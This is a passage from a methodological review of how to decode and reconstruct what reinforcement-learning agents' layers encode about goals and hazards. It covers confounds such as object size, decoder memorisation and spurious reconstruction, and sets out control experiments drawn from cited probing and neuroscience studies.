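Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret the position information in their foraging agents as evidence of memory and planning. Their decoders became more accurate as the agents trained, but training also makes behaviour more regular, which by itself makes future positions easier to predict. A decoder given only the agent's current position, direction and last few actions would show how well future positions can be predicted from habit alone.

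Wijmans and colleagues use "map" to mean a spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts. They do not claim that this representation meets the stricter definition of a cognitive map in animal research, which includes a specific mechanism in the brain.

Such words are easier to justify when the decoded content includes testable predictions about hidden objects. In the lava room, a researcher could create pairs of episodes that end with the same view but had lava in different places earlier. If the decoder draws the lava correctly in both, the difference must have come from the recurrent state, since the current view and what the decoder learned in training are the same. The researcher could then remove the lava while the agent is looking away. If the state holds a memory of the lava, the reconstruction should still show it until the agent looks back and sees bare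 floor.

Inference needs a different test. Suppose the agent trained in rooms where lava always lay next to the goal. The researcher could train the decoder in rooms without this pattern, using only moments when all the lava was in view, so that the decoder never learned to fill in hidden lava itself. If the decoder then drew lava next to the goal while that area was hidden, the inference would have come from the agent. If it drew no lava there, the agent might still expect some but encode it differently from visible lava.

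One part of a network may hold information that another part does not use. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) tests video world models with a box that closes over a ball and moves away. For 3.5 seconds afterwards, a linear probe could decode whether the ball was inside from the encoder's activations for the box, with an accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, so this is not the same as carrying a memory forward. The model's predictor had access to the same clip, but when the researchers applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's output about half a second after the box had closed, it detected the ball in only 2% of scenes. The encoder result alone might suggest that the model believed the ball was in the box, even though its predictions almost never included it.

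## Comparing how well goals and hazards are reconstructed

If a decoder draws the goal sharply and the lava as a blur, it is tempting to conclude that the agent's processing favours rewards over dangers. That argument has three premises:

1. From the same layer, a decoder reconstructs goals better than hazards.
2. The objects' size, colour, frequency and position do not explain the difference.
3. Training on reward caused the difference.

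If all three premises are true, the layer favours information about goals. No published study appears to have tested this argument with a reconstruction probe, or reported the goal–hazard difference for even one agent. The nearest evidence comes from one study that reconstructs maps that contain no hazards, and from several that use classifiers, attention, attribution or directions in activation space. These methods measure different things, so each result supports a premise only indirectly.

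### Measuring the difference

The goal–hazard difference is the goal's skill score minus the hazard's, with both measured at the same layer and on the same test levels.

Neuroscientists face a similar scoring problem when they reconstruct video of an animal from its brain activity. *Sparse-View Interpretable 3D Animal Behavior Representations for Neural Encoding and Decoding* (2026) describes two precautions for video of a mouse. The researchers black out everything beyond the mouse's outline in both the true and the reconstructed frames, so that an unchanging background can't affect the score. They also give the decoder the session's average code, without any brain activity, to measure how well it does with no information about the particular frame. A researcher could run this second check on a probe by feeding the decoder the layer's average activations. Blacking out the background is riskier,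 because it also hides a mouse drawn in the wrong place.

The choice of score can determine which object appears to be better reconstructed. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, come closest to comparing goals and hazards by reconstruction. They prompted GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to navigate text grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells, where walls block the way to a single goal. A probe received the model's activations and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted what the cell contained. Repeating this for every cell produced a map of the grid.

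The probe labelled about 70% of all cells correctly using activations from before the model began to reason about its move. It found between 83% and 99% of the goals, depending on grid size, but did worse on walls. This difference may not mean that the layer favours goals over obstacles, because the probe also labelled cells around the goal as goals. In a 15 × 15 grid, a probe that finds the goal 95% of the time and mislabels just 2% of the other 224 cells as goals would produce about 4.5 false goals per map, so fewer than one in five of its goal labels would be correct.

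Part of this pattern comes from the probe's training data. Each grid has one goal but many walls, so Arghal and colleagues repeated the rarer cell types until all types were equally common. This encourages a probe to overpredict goals, as giving rare types extra weight would. When the researchers kept only the cell with the highest goal probability, that cell was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even in the largest grids. The layer therefore encoded the goal's rough position, but the scores don't show that it encoded goals better than walls.

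Walls are also a poor stand-in for hazards, since walking into one only wastes a move. Finding a way through a maze requires information about the walls as well as the goal, so a difference in relevance to the task can't easily explain why the walls were harder to recover.

### Size, colour, frequency and position

Two objects can have very different skill scores even when a layer encodes equally precise information about them. For example, suppose a circular corridor of 20 cells contains a goal one cell long and a strip of lava three cells long. The layer encodes the centre of each object to within one cell, so each centre has three equally likely positions.

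For the goal, the best decoder gives each of three cells a probability of 1/3. Its squared error is 3 × (1/3) × (2/3), or about 0.67, against 0.95 for a decoder without activations, so the skill score is 0.30. For the lava, the middle cell of the strip's range certainly contains lava, two cells have a probability of 2/3 and two have a probability of 1/3. The error is about 0.89 against 2.55, so the skill score is 0.65. The goal score minus the lava score is −0.35, and this difference comes entirely from the objects' lengths. With a short strip of lava and a large goal, the same effect would look like a preference for goals.

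Colour can create a gap in reconstruction quality before the agent has learned anything, like the one between the cactus and the hearts in the untrained dinosaur-game network.

Skill scores correct for an object's rarity, and with balanced data the decoder is trained equally on goals and lava. But the agent itself may still have trained on many more views of one object than of the other.

Position affects the comparison because an agent that walks towards the goal tends to keep it near the middle of its view, while lava passes at the edges. If the decoder reconstructs the whole room and the goal is always in the same corner, the goal's position has no variance and its skill score is undefined. If the goal is elsewhere in only 1% of rooms, the score depends entirely on those few rooms.

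### What training changed

The simplest test of the third premise is to compare the trained agent with an untrained copy. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill score for the goal | 0.85 | 0.90 | +0.05 |
| Skill score for the hazard | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Goal–hazard difference | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.25 |

Half of the final difference of 0.50 existed before training. Training added the other half, four-fifths of it by lowering the hazard's score. For this agent, training is better described as suppressing the hazard than as enhancing the goal.

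Even this description depends on the scale. The goal's score S started at 0.85, so it had little room to improve. Its unexplained variance fell by a third, from 0.15 to 0.10, while the hazard's rose by half, from 0.40 to 0.60. If the reconstructed quantities were normally distributed, the recovered information in bits would be −½ log₂(1 − S). On that scale, the goal gains exactly as much as the hazard loses, about 0.29 bits, and about 55% of the final difference was present before training.

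The subtraction also doesn't prove that the architecture caused half of the final difference. Training may have erased the original gap and produced a new one, twice as large, for other reasons. To find out, the researcher has to change the colours or the rewards and train new agents.

An agent built on a pretrained language model needs another control besides random weights, because the model has learned a great deal before training on the task. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, for example, researchers trained language models on a maze with rewarded and punished tiles, represented by emoji. According to the review *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), these emoji had no inherent positive or negative associations. The researchers then compared activations to find one direction in activation space for rewarded routes and another for punished ones.

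The two directions were nearly opposite, and pushing a model's activations along the punishment direction made it refuse requests and report negative states. But these effects also appeared in the models before any maze training. The researchers conclude that training used an existing representation of how well things are going. So a sharp contrast between good and bad outcomes in a trained agent is not enough to show that reward training created it.

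Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, ran the same tests on the same layouts before and after maze training. In their mazes, a gust of wind carries the agent to a tile worth +15 or −15 points. In one set of tests, they also swapped which tile was good and bad while keeping the landing positions the same, so that position could not stand in for reward. They measured how much a direction that separates good from bad outcomes adds to a prediction of future reward. Its share of the explained variation rose from 3% before training to 38% afterwards.

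This design is close to one that could compare goals with hazards, although it measures the value of an outcome and doesn't reconstruct objects. The main result comes from one training run. In a second run with smaller batches and a different schedule, the share reached only 9%, but that model also learned the maze less well, with an average reward of −19.7 against −4.4 in the first run.

A researcher can also keep the scenes the same and vary the reward. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) did this with driving agents and measured attention, the weights that determine how much each input contributes to an encoder's summary of the scene. The weights for all 280 inputs add up to 1. All the agents lost reward for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. A second reward function added rewards for following the planned route. A third also added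 a penalty for getting too close to a collision and terms for speed and comfort.

The agent trained with the second reward function gave 33.5% of its attention to the route and 4.2% to other road users, a ratio of 8 to 1. For the agent trained with the third, the figures were 16.4% and 5.6%, or 2.9 to 1. Each ratio means little on its own, because the route has 10 inputs and the other road users have 40. Per input, the ratios are 32 to 1 and 12 to 1. By either measure, the ratio was 2.7 times as high for the agent trained without the extra reward terms. Comparing two agents cancels fixed differences between the objects, such as their number of inputs, and this also applies to reconstruction scores.

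The experiment does not show that the proximity penalty alone caused the shift, because the third reward function added three terms at once. Benabdelouahad and colleagues also analysed only one agent per reward function, and each agent's driving determined what it saw. Changes in attention to hazards are also harder to interpret because the weights must add up to 1, so more attention to one object means less for the rest. A layer, however, can become better at encoding goals and hazards at the same time.

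### Hazards that a skilled agent rarely meets

Agents typically step into lava often at the start of training and hardly ever at the end. The later training data then contain few close views of lava, so training does little to maintain the network's encoding of it, and learning other things may overwrite that encoding. The critic gets even less training signal about lava, because if the policy never enters it, the penalty of −1 never appears in the returns the critic learns to predict. A low hazard score could therefore be a side effect of avoiding hazards successfully.

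*Visual Hide and Seek* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2019), an early study with classifiers, offers some evidence on this point. Its agents were trained to hide from a pursuer in a simulated 3D room. A hider earned 0.001 for each step it survived and lost 1 when the pursuer caught it. The researchers varied the hider's speed, the pursuer's behaviour, the map and the reward, then trained simple classifiers on each hider's middle-layer activations to detect whether the pursuer was in view.

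| Hider | Average steps survived | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random weights | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 500 | 90.8% | 76.8% | 14.0 |
| Faster | 526 | 89.7% | 72.9% | 16.8 |
| Slower | 73 | 83.5% | 78.3% | 5.2 |
| Rewarded for staying out of sight | 236 | 95.8% | 77.5% | 18.3 |
| Rewarded for staying out of sight, faster | 406 | 78.1% | 72.2% | 5.9 |
| Pursuer searches at random | 277 | 96.4% | 77.8% | 18.6 |
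| Pursuer searches at random, maps vary | 291 | 95.9% | 79.1% | 16.8 |

The fast hider with a reward for staying out of sight had the lowest accuracy, although it survived for 406 steps on average. Chen and colleagues conclude that moderate weaknesses make agents learn better features, because a strong agent can do without good features.

The untrained controls weaken this conclusion. The plain faster hider survived longest, yet its accuracy improved more over random weights than the basic hider's did. Accuracy with random weights also varied, which suggests that frames from some variants were harder to classify. Chance may also explain part of the pattern, because each variant had only one policy. The results still show that survival is a poor guide to how well an agent's layers represent a hazard. They cannot be used to compare goals with hazards, because the game has no goal object.

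### Hazards that matter only when near

Lava on the far side of the room seldom changes the best next move, while lava in the next cell can end the episode. A score averaged over all distances hides this difference. In the invented example, the hazard's score of 0.40 might break down like this:

| Distance from the agent | Share of the hazard's variance | Hazard score | Goal score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
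| Next cell | 20% | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Two or three cells | 30% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Farther away | 50% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The overall hazard score is the average of the scores at each distance, weighted by their shares of the variance. The overall difference is still 0.50, but where a mistake would be fatal, the decoder reconstructs the hazard slightly better than the goal. The agent doesn't neglect danger, since its layer encodes the goal at any distance and lava mainly when the lava can affect the next move.

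Nearby objects may also be easier to recover for reasons unrelated to training, such as covering more pixels in a first-person view. The untrained-network control therefore needs scores at each distance too.

The driving agents show how averaging can hide the effect of danger. For the agent with the proximity penalty, Benabdelouahad and colleagues correlated attention to other road users with the risk of a collision. When they pooled all moments from all drives, the correlation was only 0.09. When they calculated it within each drive and averaged over the 31 drives in which risk varied substantially, it was 0.29. The penalty itself applied only when a collision was less than 1.5 seconds away:

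penalty = 0.2 × max(0, 1 − T / 1.5)

where T is the estimated time to collision in seconds. At 0.75 seconds the agent loses 0.1 per step, and at 2 seconds it loses nothing.

In 16 of 26 drives, the agent with the nearby-danger penalty paid more attention to other road users than the agent without it, even in calm moments. The researchers call this a learned habit of vigilance. The reported average gap of 151% covers only those 16 drives, and in the other 10 the gap was absent or reversed. It is therefore uncertain whether a nearby-danger penalty also makes agents keep track of distant dangers.

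### When all three premises hold

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion applies only to one layer at one moment. A later layer may keep only the action chosen in response to the hazard. A layer's contents can also change quickly. In the grid study, the accuracy of the maps decoded from the language model's activations fell from 75% before it reasoned about its next move to 60% afterwards, shortly before it acted. The goal also became harder to recover. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the activations had shifted towards information about the next action.

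*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) reports a similar selectivity in an agent trained to pursue many goals, some of which it could satisfy in more than one way. The agent's activations clearly indicated whether it was in a rewarding state, but classifiers could not recover the status of every condition in the goal. Some of those conditions belonged to options the agent might not have been pursuing. A low score for an object may therefore mean that it belongs to a plan the agent isn't currently following.

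An agent can pay attention to hazards even when its reward function has no penalties. In 2020, researchers analysed an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with random levels in which the player dodges enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin, the only source of reward. They used attribution, which estimates how much each part of a layer's activations raises or lowers an output. By this measure, some objects raised the agent's estimate of future reward and others lowered it, and the agent relied on obstacles and enemies as well as coins to make that estimate.

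Attribution measures an object's influence on an output, while reconstruction measures how much detail a layer holds about it. A buzzsaw could strongly lower the expected reward even if the layer encoded only that one was nearby. To check that the agent used what they had found, the CoinRun researchers edited its weights to blind it to buzzsaws. It then failed on 12.76% of levels because of buzzsaws, up from 0.37%. This shows that hazards mattered to the agent, even though it had never received a penalty for touching one.

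### A controlled experiment

A sound experiment would use a goal tile and a hazard tile that differ only in colour and reward. Each would appear once in every room, with positions drawn from the same distribution. The rooms should have corridors narrow enough that the agent often has to go around the hazard, since a single hazard tile in an open room would rarely be in the way. Each episode needs a new layout, because when the CoinRun researchers trained an agent on only 100 fixed levels, the features they found focused on irrelevant background objects.

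Four groups of agents would then train from scratch:

| Group | Green tile | Red tile |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +1, ends the episode | −1, ends the episode |
| Colours swapped | −1, ends the episode | +1, ends the episode |
| Penalty removed | +1, ends the episode | 0, ends the episode |
| Harmless tile | +1, ends the episode | No effect |

Reversing both rewards would be the same as swapping the colours, because nothing else distinguishes the tiles. The swapped group needs its own training because a standard agent has learned to seek green and would walk into the hazard if the researcher only recoloured the tiles.

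If the effects of reward and colour simply add up, the first two groups are enough to separate them. Let r be the advantage of being the goal and c the advantage of being green. The goal–hazard difference is r + c in the standard group and r − c in the swapped group. If the measured differences are 0.50 and 0.10, then r is their average, 0.30, and c is half their difference, 0.20. In untrained copies, r should be close to zero because no reward has affected their weights, so a value far from zero means something is wrong with the matching.

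The last two groups show how the penalty affects the hazard's score. If the penalty is removed but the tile still ends the episode, the agent has a reason to avoid it, because entering it forfeits the goal. The harmless tile gives a baseline for an object that doesn't matter. If the goal scores 0.80, the penalised hazard 0.60 and the harmless tile 0.30, training has made the layer keep information about hazards as well as goals, though more about goals. If the penalised hazard also scores 0.30, the layer keeps about as much information about it as about the harmless tile. These two groups also need versions with swapped colours, since red may be easier or harder to recover than green.

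All agents, including the untrained copies, should process the same set of test observations, with scripted visits to both tiles from every distance.

Each trained agent counts as one data point, however many frames it processes. If the difference varies between agents with a standard deviation of 0.15, three agents give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.37, which is too wide to detect an effect of 0.30. Ten agents narrow it to about ±0.11.

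Separate decoders for the actor's and critic's branches are especially useful for this comparison. The actor needs the location of nearby lava to choose its next move. If the agent always avoids lava, the critic needs that location only when a detour around the lava delays the reward. The difference in how well goals and hazards are reconstructed may therefore be larger in the critic's branch.

The researcher should choose the main layer, decoder and distance band before looking at the results. Four layers, two decoders and three distance bands give 24 differences to test. If none of them were real, a 5% significance threshold would produce 1.2 false positives on average.

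### Agents with adjustable threat avoidance

Agents that could serve in such an experiment already exist. Prasad (2027), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents in small grid worlds with adjustable versions of behaviour modelled on psychological disorders. Two of these concern hazards. The "anxiety" setting penalises the agent for having threats in view, and the "mania" setting penalises it for not having them in view. If k of n threats are visible, the rewards become

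r′ = r − w × k/n for threat avoidance

r′ = r − w × (1 − k/n) for threat seeking

where w sets the strength. With w at 0.3 and one of two threats in view, either agent loses 0.15 per step.

In one environment, the agent can take a corridor lined with lava to a valuable goal or an open route to a goal worth 15% as much. Ordinary agents chose the risky goal 73% of the time. In the avoidance setting, that share fell to 43%, then 20%, 10% and zero as w rose from 0.01 to 0.3. In another environment, strong threat seeking raised the share of episodes that ended in death from zero to 70%. Prasad trained at least ten agents at each strength.

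Some control agents received penalties with the same sizes and frequency as those given to the anxious agents, but shuffled so that they no longer depended on which threats were in view. These control agents mostly kept to the risky route. Comparing probe reconstructions from the two groups would separate the effect of learning about threats from the effect of any extra penalty.

The published evidence is mostly behavioural, and Prasad did not train decoders. The only relevant analysis of the networks' internals compared how different agents' encoders arranged the same 1,500 observations, on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement. Compared with ordinary agents, the anxious agents scored 0.87 and the threat-seeking agents 0.75. Interpreting these scores requires knowing how similar two ordinary agents from separate training runs are. The measure also can't show whether the differences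 are due to the lava, the goal or something else.

Researchers could answer that question by using a reconstruction probe to measure the lava's skill score at each strength. Comparing the two settings would help separate possible explanations, because an agent that seeks out threats without stepping into them needs as much information about their location as one that avoids them. If the lava's score rises in both settings, the cause is probably its relevance to the task. If it rises only in the avoidance setting, the penalty on visible threats may have a more specific effect.

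Two features of the agents would need changing first. The critic receives k/n as an extra input, so information about threats can reach it without passing through the encoder, and the encoder may have less need to keep it. The penalty also depends on the number of visible threats, not their distance, so an agent can reduce it by turning away, which requires only a rough idea of where the lava is.

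Prasad's results also show why an experiment that removes a penalty must remove it from the start of training. When five strongly anxious agents continued training without the penalty, they still chose the risky goal only 20% of the time on average, apparently because they never went close enough to discover that the penalty was gone. Another group trained with a temporary penalty on the safe route, and afterwards chose the risky goal 93% of the time.

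## Errors that come from the decoder or its training data

A decoder trained on an agent's activations also learns what rooms usually look like. It can then fill in an object that the layer holds no information about, and the result may look as sharp as a genuine reconstruction. A researcher has to break the patterns the decoder could be relying on to find out how much of the picture comes from the agent's activations.

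### Lava that the decoder infers from a wall

Suppose every training room has one inner wall block with lava in the cell directly to its right, and the layer encodes the block's position but nothing separate about the lava. The decoder will still draw the lava in the correct cell every time and get a skill score of 1.

Even a linear decoder does this. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, point out that the output of a linear regression is always a weighted sum of its training targets:

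ô = m₁o₁ + m₂o₂ + … + mₙoₙ

Here o₁ to oₙ are the training observations, and the activations affect only the weights m₁ to mₙ. In every training room, the lava value of an inner cell equals the wall value of the cell to its left. The decoder's output is a weighted sum of those rooms, so it draws as much lava in an inner cell as wall in the cell to the left, whatever activations it receives.

To expose the error, the researcher generates new rooms in which the lava is equally likely to be in any of 20 cells but is never next to the block, then runs the frozen agent and the old decoder on them. If the decoder still draws lava beside the block, its squared error is 2, with 1 from the cell where it missed the lava and 1 from the cell where it wrongly drew it. A constant guess has an error of 0.95, so the skill score is 1 − 2/0.95, or about −1.1.

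A low score in the new rooms may mean that the layer lacks separate information about the lava, or that the layer has it but the decoder learned to use the block because it was easier to read. Training a second decoder on the rearranged rooms distinguishes these cases. If the second decoder recovers the lava, the layer encodes it separately from the block. If even a powerful decoder fails, the layer probably encodes only the block, perhaps because the block was all the agent needed in its own training rooms.

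Decoders that produce words have a similar problem. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studied methods in which one language model describes another's activations. The test questions concerned facts about something in the input text, such as a country's currency. The best method answered 64% of questions correctly using Llama 3's activations, and Llama 3 did equally well when given only the text and the question. In a further experiment, the describing model had stored facts that the model under study lacked, and it generated answers from its own knowledge.

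### Levels that the decoder remembers

If the agent and the decoder encounter only 100 levels, identifying the current level takes at most log₂ 100, about 6.6 bits. Describing a room in full can take about 52 bits. For example, an eight by eight room with walls around the edge has 36 inner cells. One goal and four lava cells can be placed in them in about 1.9 million ways, which is about 21 bits, and the other 31 cells add one bit each if each can be either of two colours. A decoder that has memorised the levels can therefore reconstruct the whole room from a layer that holds fewer than seven bits.

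The clue that identifies the level may have nothing to do with the task. For example, twelve floor tiles have 4,096 possible colour patterns, enough to identify nearly all of the 100 levels. The decoder would still reconstruct the lava perfectly from a layer that had kept those colours but lost all information about the lava.

Testing the decoder on whole levels left out of its training data shows how much it has memorised. If its reconstruction of lava scores 0.95 on new episodes in familiar levels and 0.30 on held-out levels, most of the first score came from recognising the level. The held-out levels should still be ones the agent trained on, or the drop could also mean that the agent encodes unfamiliar levels poorly.

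New levels are a weak test if they closely resemble the training levels. A stricter split holds out a whole kind of room, such as every room with lava in the top-left quarter. A linear decoder with separate weights for each cell will always fail this test, because its output is a weighted sum of the training rooms, none of which has lava in that quarter. The test requires a decoder that applies the same weights at every position.

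### Convincing images from shuffled brain activity

Neuroscientists have encountered these problems when reconstructing photographs from the brain activity of people looking at them. Some recent methods translate the activity into numerical features of the photograph and its caption, then pass these features to an image generator. Shirakawa and colleagues tested two such methods on the dataset the methods' developers had used to report realistic results, and on another dataset whose training and test pictures came from different categories.

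On the second dataset, the images still looked realistic but were much less accurate. Even when the person had seen a simple geometric shape, the methods produced a realistic picture of something else. An older method that used no text features gave faithful results on both datasets.

The first dataset has about 30,000 brain recordings per person, but its photographs fall into only about 40 groups, such as giraffes and tennis, and the test photographs closely resemble the training ones. When Shirakawa and colleagues left a whole group out of training, the accuracy of identifying that group from the predicted features was often 0%.

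A more common test did not reveal this failure. In that test, a prediction is correct if it is closer to the true photograph than to one other photograph, so guessing is right half the time. Accuracy often stayed above 50% even for the removed groups. Suppose the test photographs come equally from two categories, and a method always tells the categories apart but can't distinguish photographs within them. Half the comparisons are within a category, where it scores 50%, and half are between categories, where it scores 100%, so its overall accuracy is 75%.

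The researchers then shuffled the brain data separately for each measured point in the brain, which removed its connection to the photographs. They generated five images for each photograph and kept the one most similar to it. Some of the selected images were still convincing. The developers of one of the two methods had used the same selection rule to present their results.

*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of work on reconstructing imagined pictures, describes the extreme case. The less the output depends on the brain signal, the closer it gets to the generator's typical picture for the inferred category, yet it looks just as realistic.

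The equivalent test for an agent is to give the trained decoder activations from a different room. The pictures will look as good as before, but they should no longer match the true rooms. If the score for lava hardly falls, the activations contributed little to it. Swapping whole sets of activations is better than shuffling each unit separately, because separate shuffling creates combinations the network never produces. Swapping only between frames of the same level shows how much the layer encodes about the current moment, in addition to which level the agent is in.

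Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, measure the value of a convincing result by the ratio

Λ = P(convincing | genuine) / P(convincing | spurious)

In their illustration, 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90% of spurious ones. The ratio is about 1.06, so realism is almost no evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. A harder test is whether the reconstruction can be used to pick out the true picture from 100 candidates. If genuine reconstructions pass 90% of the time and spurious ones 1% of the time, the ratio is 90. For the lava room, the 100 candidates should have the same walls, goal and floor and differ only in where the lava is. Otherwise a decoder could pass by reconstructing the walls correctly, even if it put the lava in the wrong place.

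Choosing examples after seeing the reconstructions also weakens the evidence. A decoder that places the lava at random in one of 20 cells has a 64% chance of getting at least one of 20 frames right. Researchers should therefore select the frames for a figure at random or before seeing the reconstructions.

*BrainBits* (2024), by Mayo, Wang and colleagues, measured how much brain data is needed by methods for reconstructing images from it. They forced the roughly 14,000 measurements used by one method through a bottleneck of 50 numbers. The method kept between 75% and 100% of its original performance, depending on the measure of image quality. They recommend reporting performance at several bottleneck sizes, along with a baseline trained on random noise instead of brain data and a ceiling measured by giving the generator perfect features.

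A bottleneck curve is harder to interpret for a small grid world. The positions of one goal and one lava cell need only four coordinates, so a narrow bottleneck may be enough because the room is simple, rather than because the decoder produces details that are missing from its input.

### Baselines and what they rule out

Each control targets a different explanation for a good reconstruction.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
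|---|---|
| Average image | The object is usually in the same place |
| Shuffled activations | The decoder draws a typical room whatever it receives |
| Rearranged objects | The decoder infers one object from another |
| Held-out levels | The decoder recognises the level and recalls its layout |
| Untrained network | The architecture passes the information on without learning |
| Decoder on the raw input | The decoder works out the answer itself |
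| Decoder on an autoencoder | Ordinary image compression would keep the same information |
| Random labels | The decoder can memorise arbitrary answers |

The skill score already uses the average image as a baseline, and classifiers need an equivalent one. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), one probe had an F1 score of 31.0%. F1 combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases found. Always answering "yes" scored 12.8%, so the probe had learned something, but the researchers considered the improvement small.

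For the untrained-network control, one random copy is not enough. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. To avoid similar mistakes with neural networks, the paper recommends training the same probe on B copies with different random weights and calculating

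p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100, it is about 0.0099. In one test, probes used the layers of the language model BERT to predict whether a film review was positive. They beat random guessing at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those of 100 random copies at any layer.

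The same could easily happen with brightly coloured lava. To test whether training suppressed the lava, the researcher would instead count the random copies that score at least as low as the trained agent. Either test covers only one trained agent.

The meaning of a decoder's score on the raw input depends on the target. If the target is the observation itself, the decoder only has to copy its input, so its score is a ceiling. If a decoder blurs small lava cells even when it receives the original image, it can't show that an agent's layer has lost those cells.

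When the target is not directly visible, a decoder trained on the raw input tests whether a probe could predict the target without the agent. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* used linear probes on a box-pushing agent to predict whether it would step onto each square and, if so, from which direction it would next do so. Probes with only 160 parameters did far better on the agent's activations at that square than similar probes did on the raw observation. Adding the eight surrounding squares to the probes' input helped a great deal with the raw observation but hardly at all with the activations. The agent's network had apparently already gathered the relevant information at each square.

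The autoencoder control compares the agent's layer with an autoencoder's code of the same size, learned from the same frames without reward. If lava is equally clear in reconstructions from both, ordinary compression could explain why the agent's layer keeps it. If the agent's layer keeps the lava and loses the floor colours while the autoencoder does the opposite, reward is a more plausible cause.

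### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

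| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained only 0.1 percentage points on the real task but memorised far more random labels. Shrinking its hidden layer barely reduced its accuracy and greatly increased selectivity. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably increase selectivity.

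Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which helps the probe guess their parts of speech.

In the lava room, levels can take the place of words. The researcher pairs each training level with another level at random, and the decoder must draw the lava from the partner level. It can do this only by recognising the current level and memorising the partner's layout. If, in new episodes of the same levels, the decoder scores 0.90 on the real lava and 0.85 on the partner's lava, memorising could explain most of the real score. The control is useful only when training and test levels overlap, because no decoder could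 guess the random partner of a new level.

A related control keeps the real labels but shuffles them within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses it for probes that predict whether copying a language model's hidden state into another run will succeed. States from early in the model's reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 probes in their main analysis outperformed these controls. For an agent, shuffling labels within each level could show whether a probe recovers changes within the level or only identifies the level.

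Control tasks remain in use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes them as a baseline for probes. However, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task may bear little resemblance to the real one. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe reached 74.48% on a random-label task, which made it look like the least selective of the probes, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A layer that clearly identifies each word makes random labels easier to memorise, yet the method attributes all success with those labels to the probe. Similarly, a layer that clearly identifies each level could lower a decoder's selectivity even if the layer also encoded the lava well.

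### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. They then measure how many bits the sender must transmit for the receiver to recover all the labels. The easier the labels are to predict from the activations, the fewer bits the sender needs.

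In one version, called online coding, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block costs the same as it would without a probe. After each block, both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use it to compress the next block. With K possible labels and blocks ending at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total length in bits is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | activations)

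where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels.

For example, suppose the lava is equally likely to be in any of 16 cells, and the researcher has one frame from each of 1,600 levels. Without a probe, each position costs 4 bits, or 6,400 bits in total. Decoders for two layers might then have these costs:

| Frames | Layer A, bits per frame | Layer B, bits per frame |
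|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 4 | 4 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 201–400 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 401–800 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 801–1,600 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total bits | 610 | 1,730 |

By the last block, both decoders have the same loss, so the layers would look equal under an ordinary probe. The description length shows that the lava's position is much easier to learn from layer A.

Voita and Titov found that a large probe on ELMo's first layer reached 97.5% accuracy on parts of speech and 91.9% on random labels, but the random labels had an online code more than five times as long (515,000 bits against 96,000). Code lengths also stayed stable across ten probe settings. However, a decoder with a short code may still be relying on correlated objects. If lava always lies beside a wall block, the decoder will learn that rule from very few frames.

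### Simple or powerful decoders

The main argument for a simple decoder is that it can do less computation of its own. Information that a linear decoder can recover is also easy for the agent's next layer to use, because that layer starts by computing weighted sums of the same activations. Simple decoders also memorise less of their training data. But the wall block example shows that even a linear decoder can draw an object that the layer does not encode separately.

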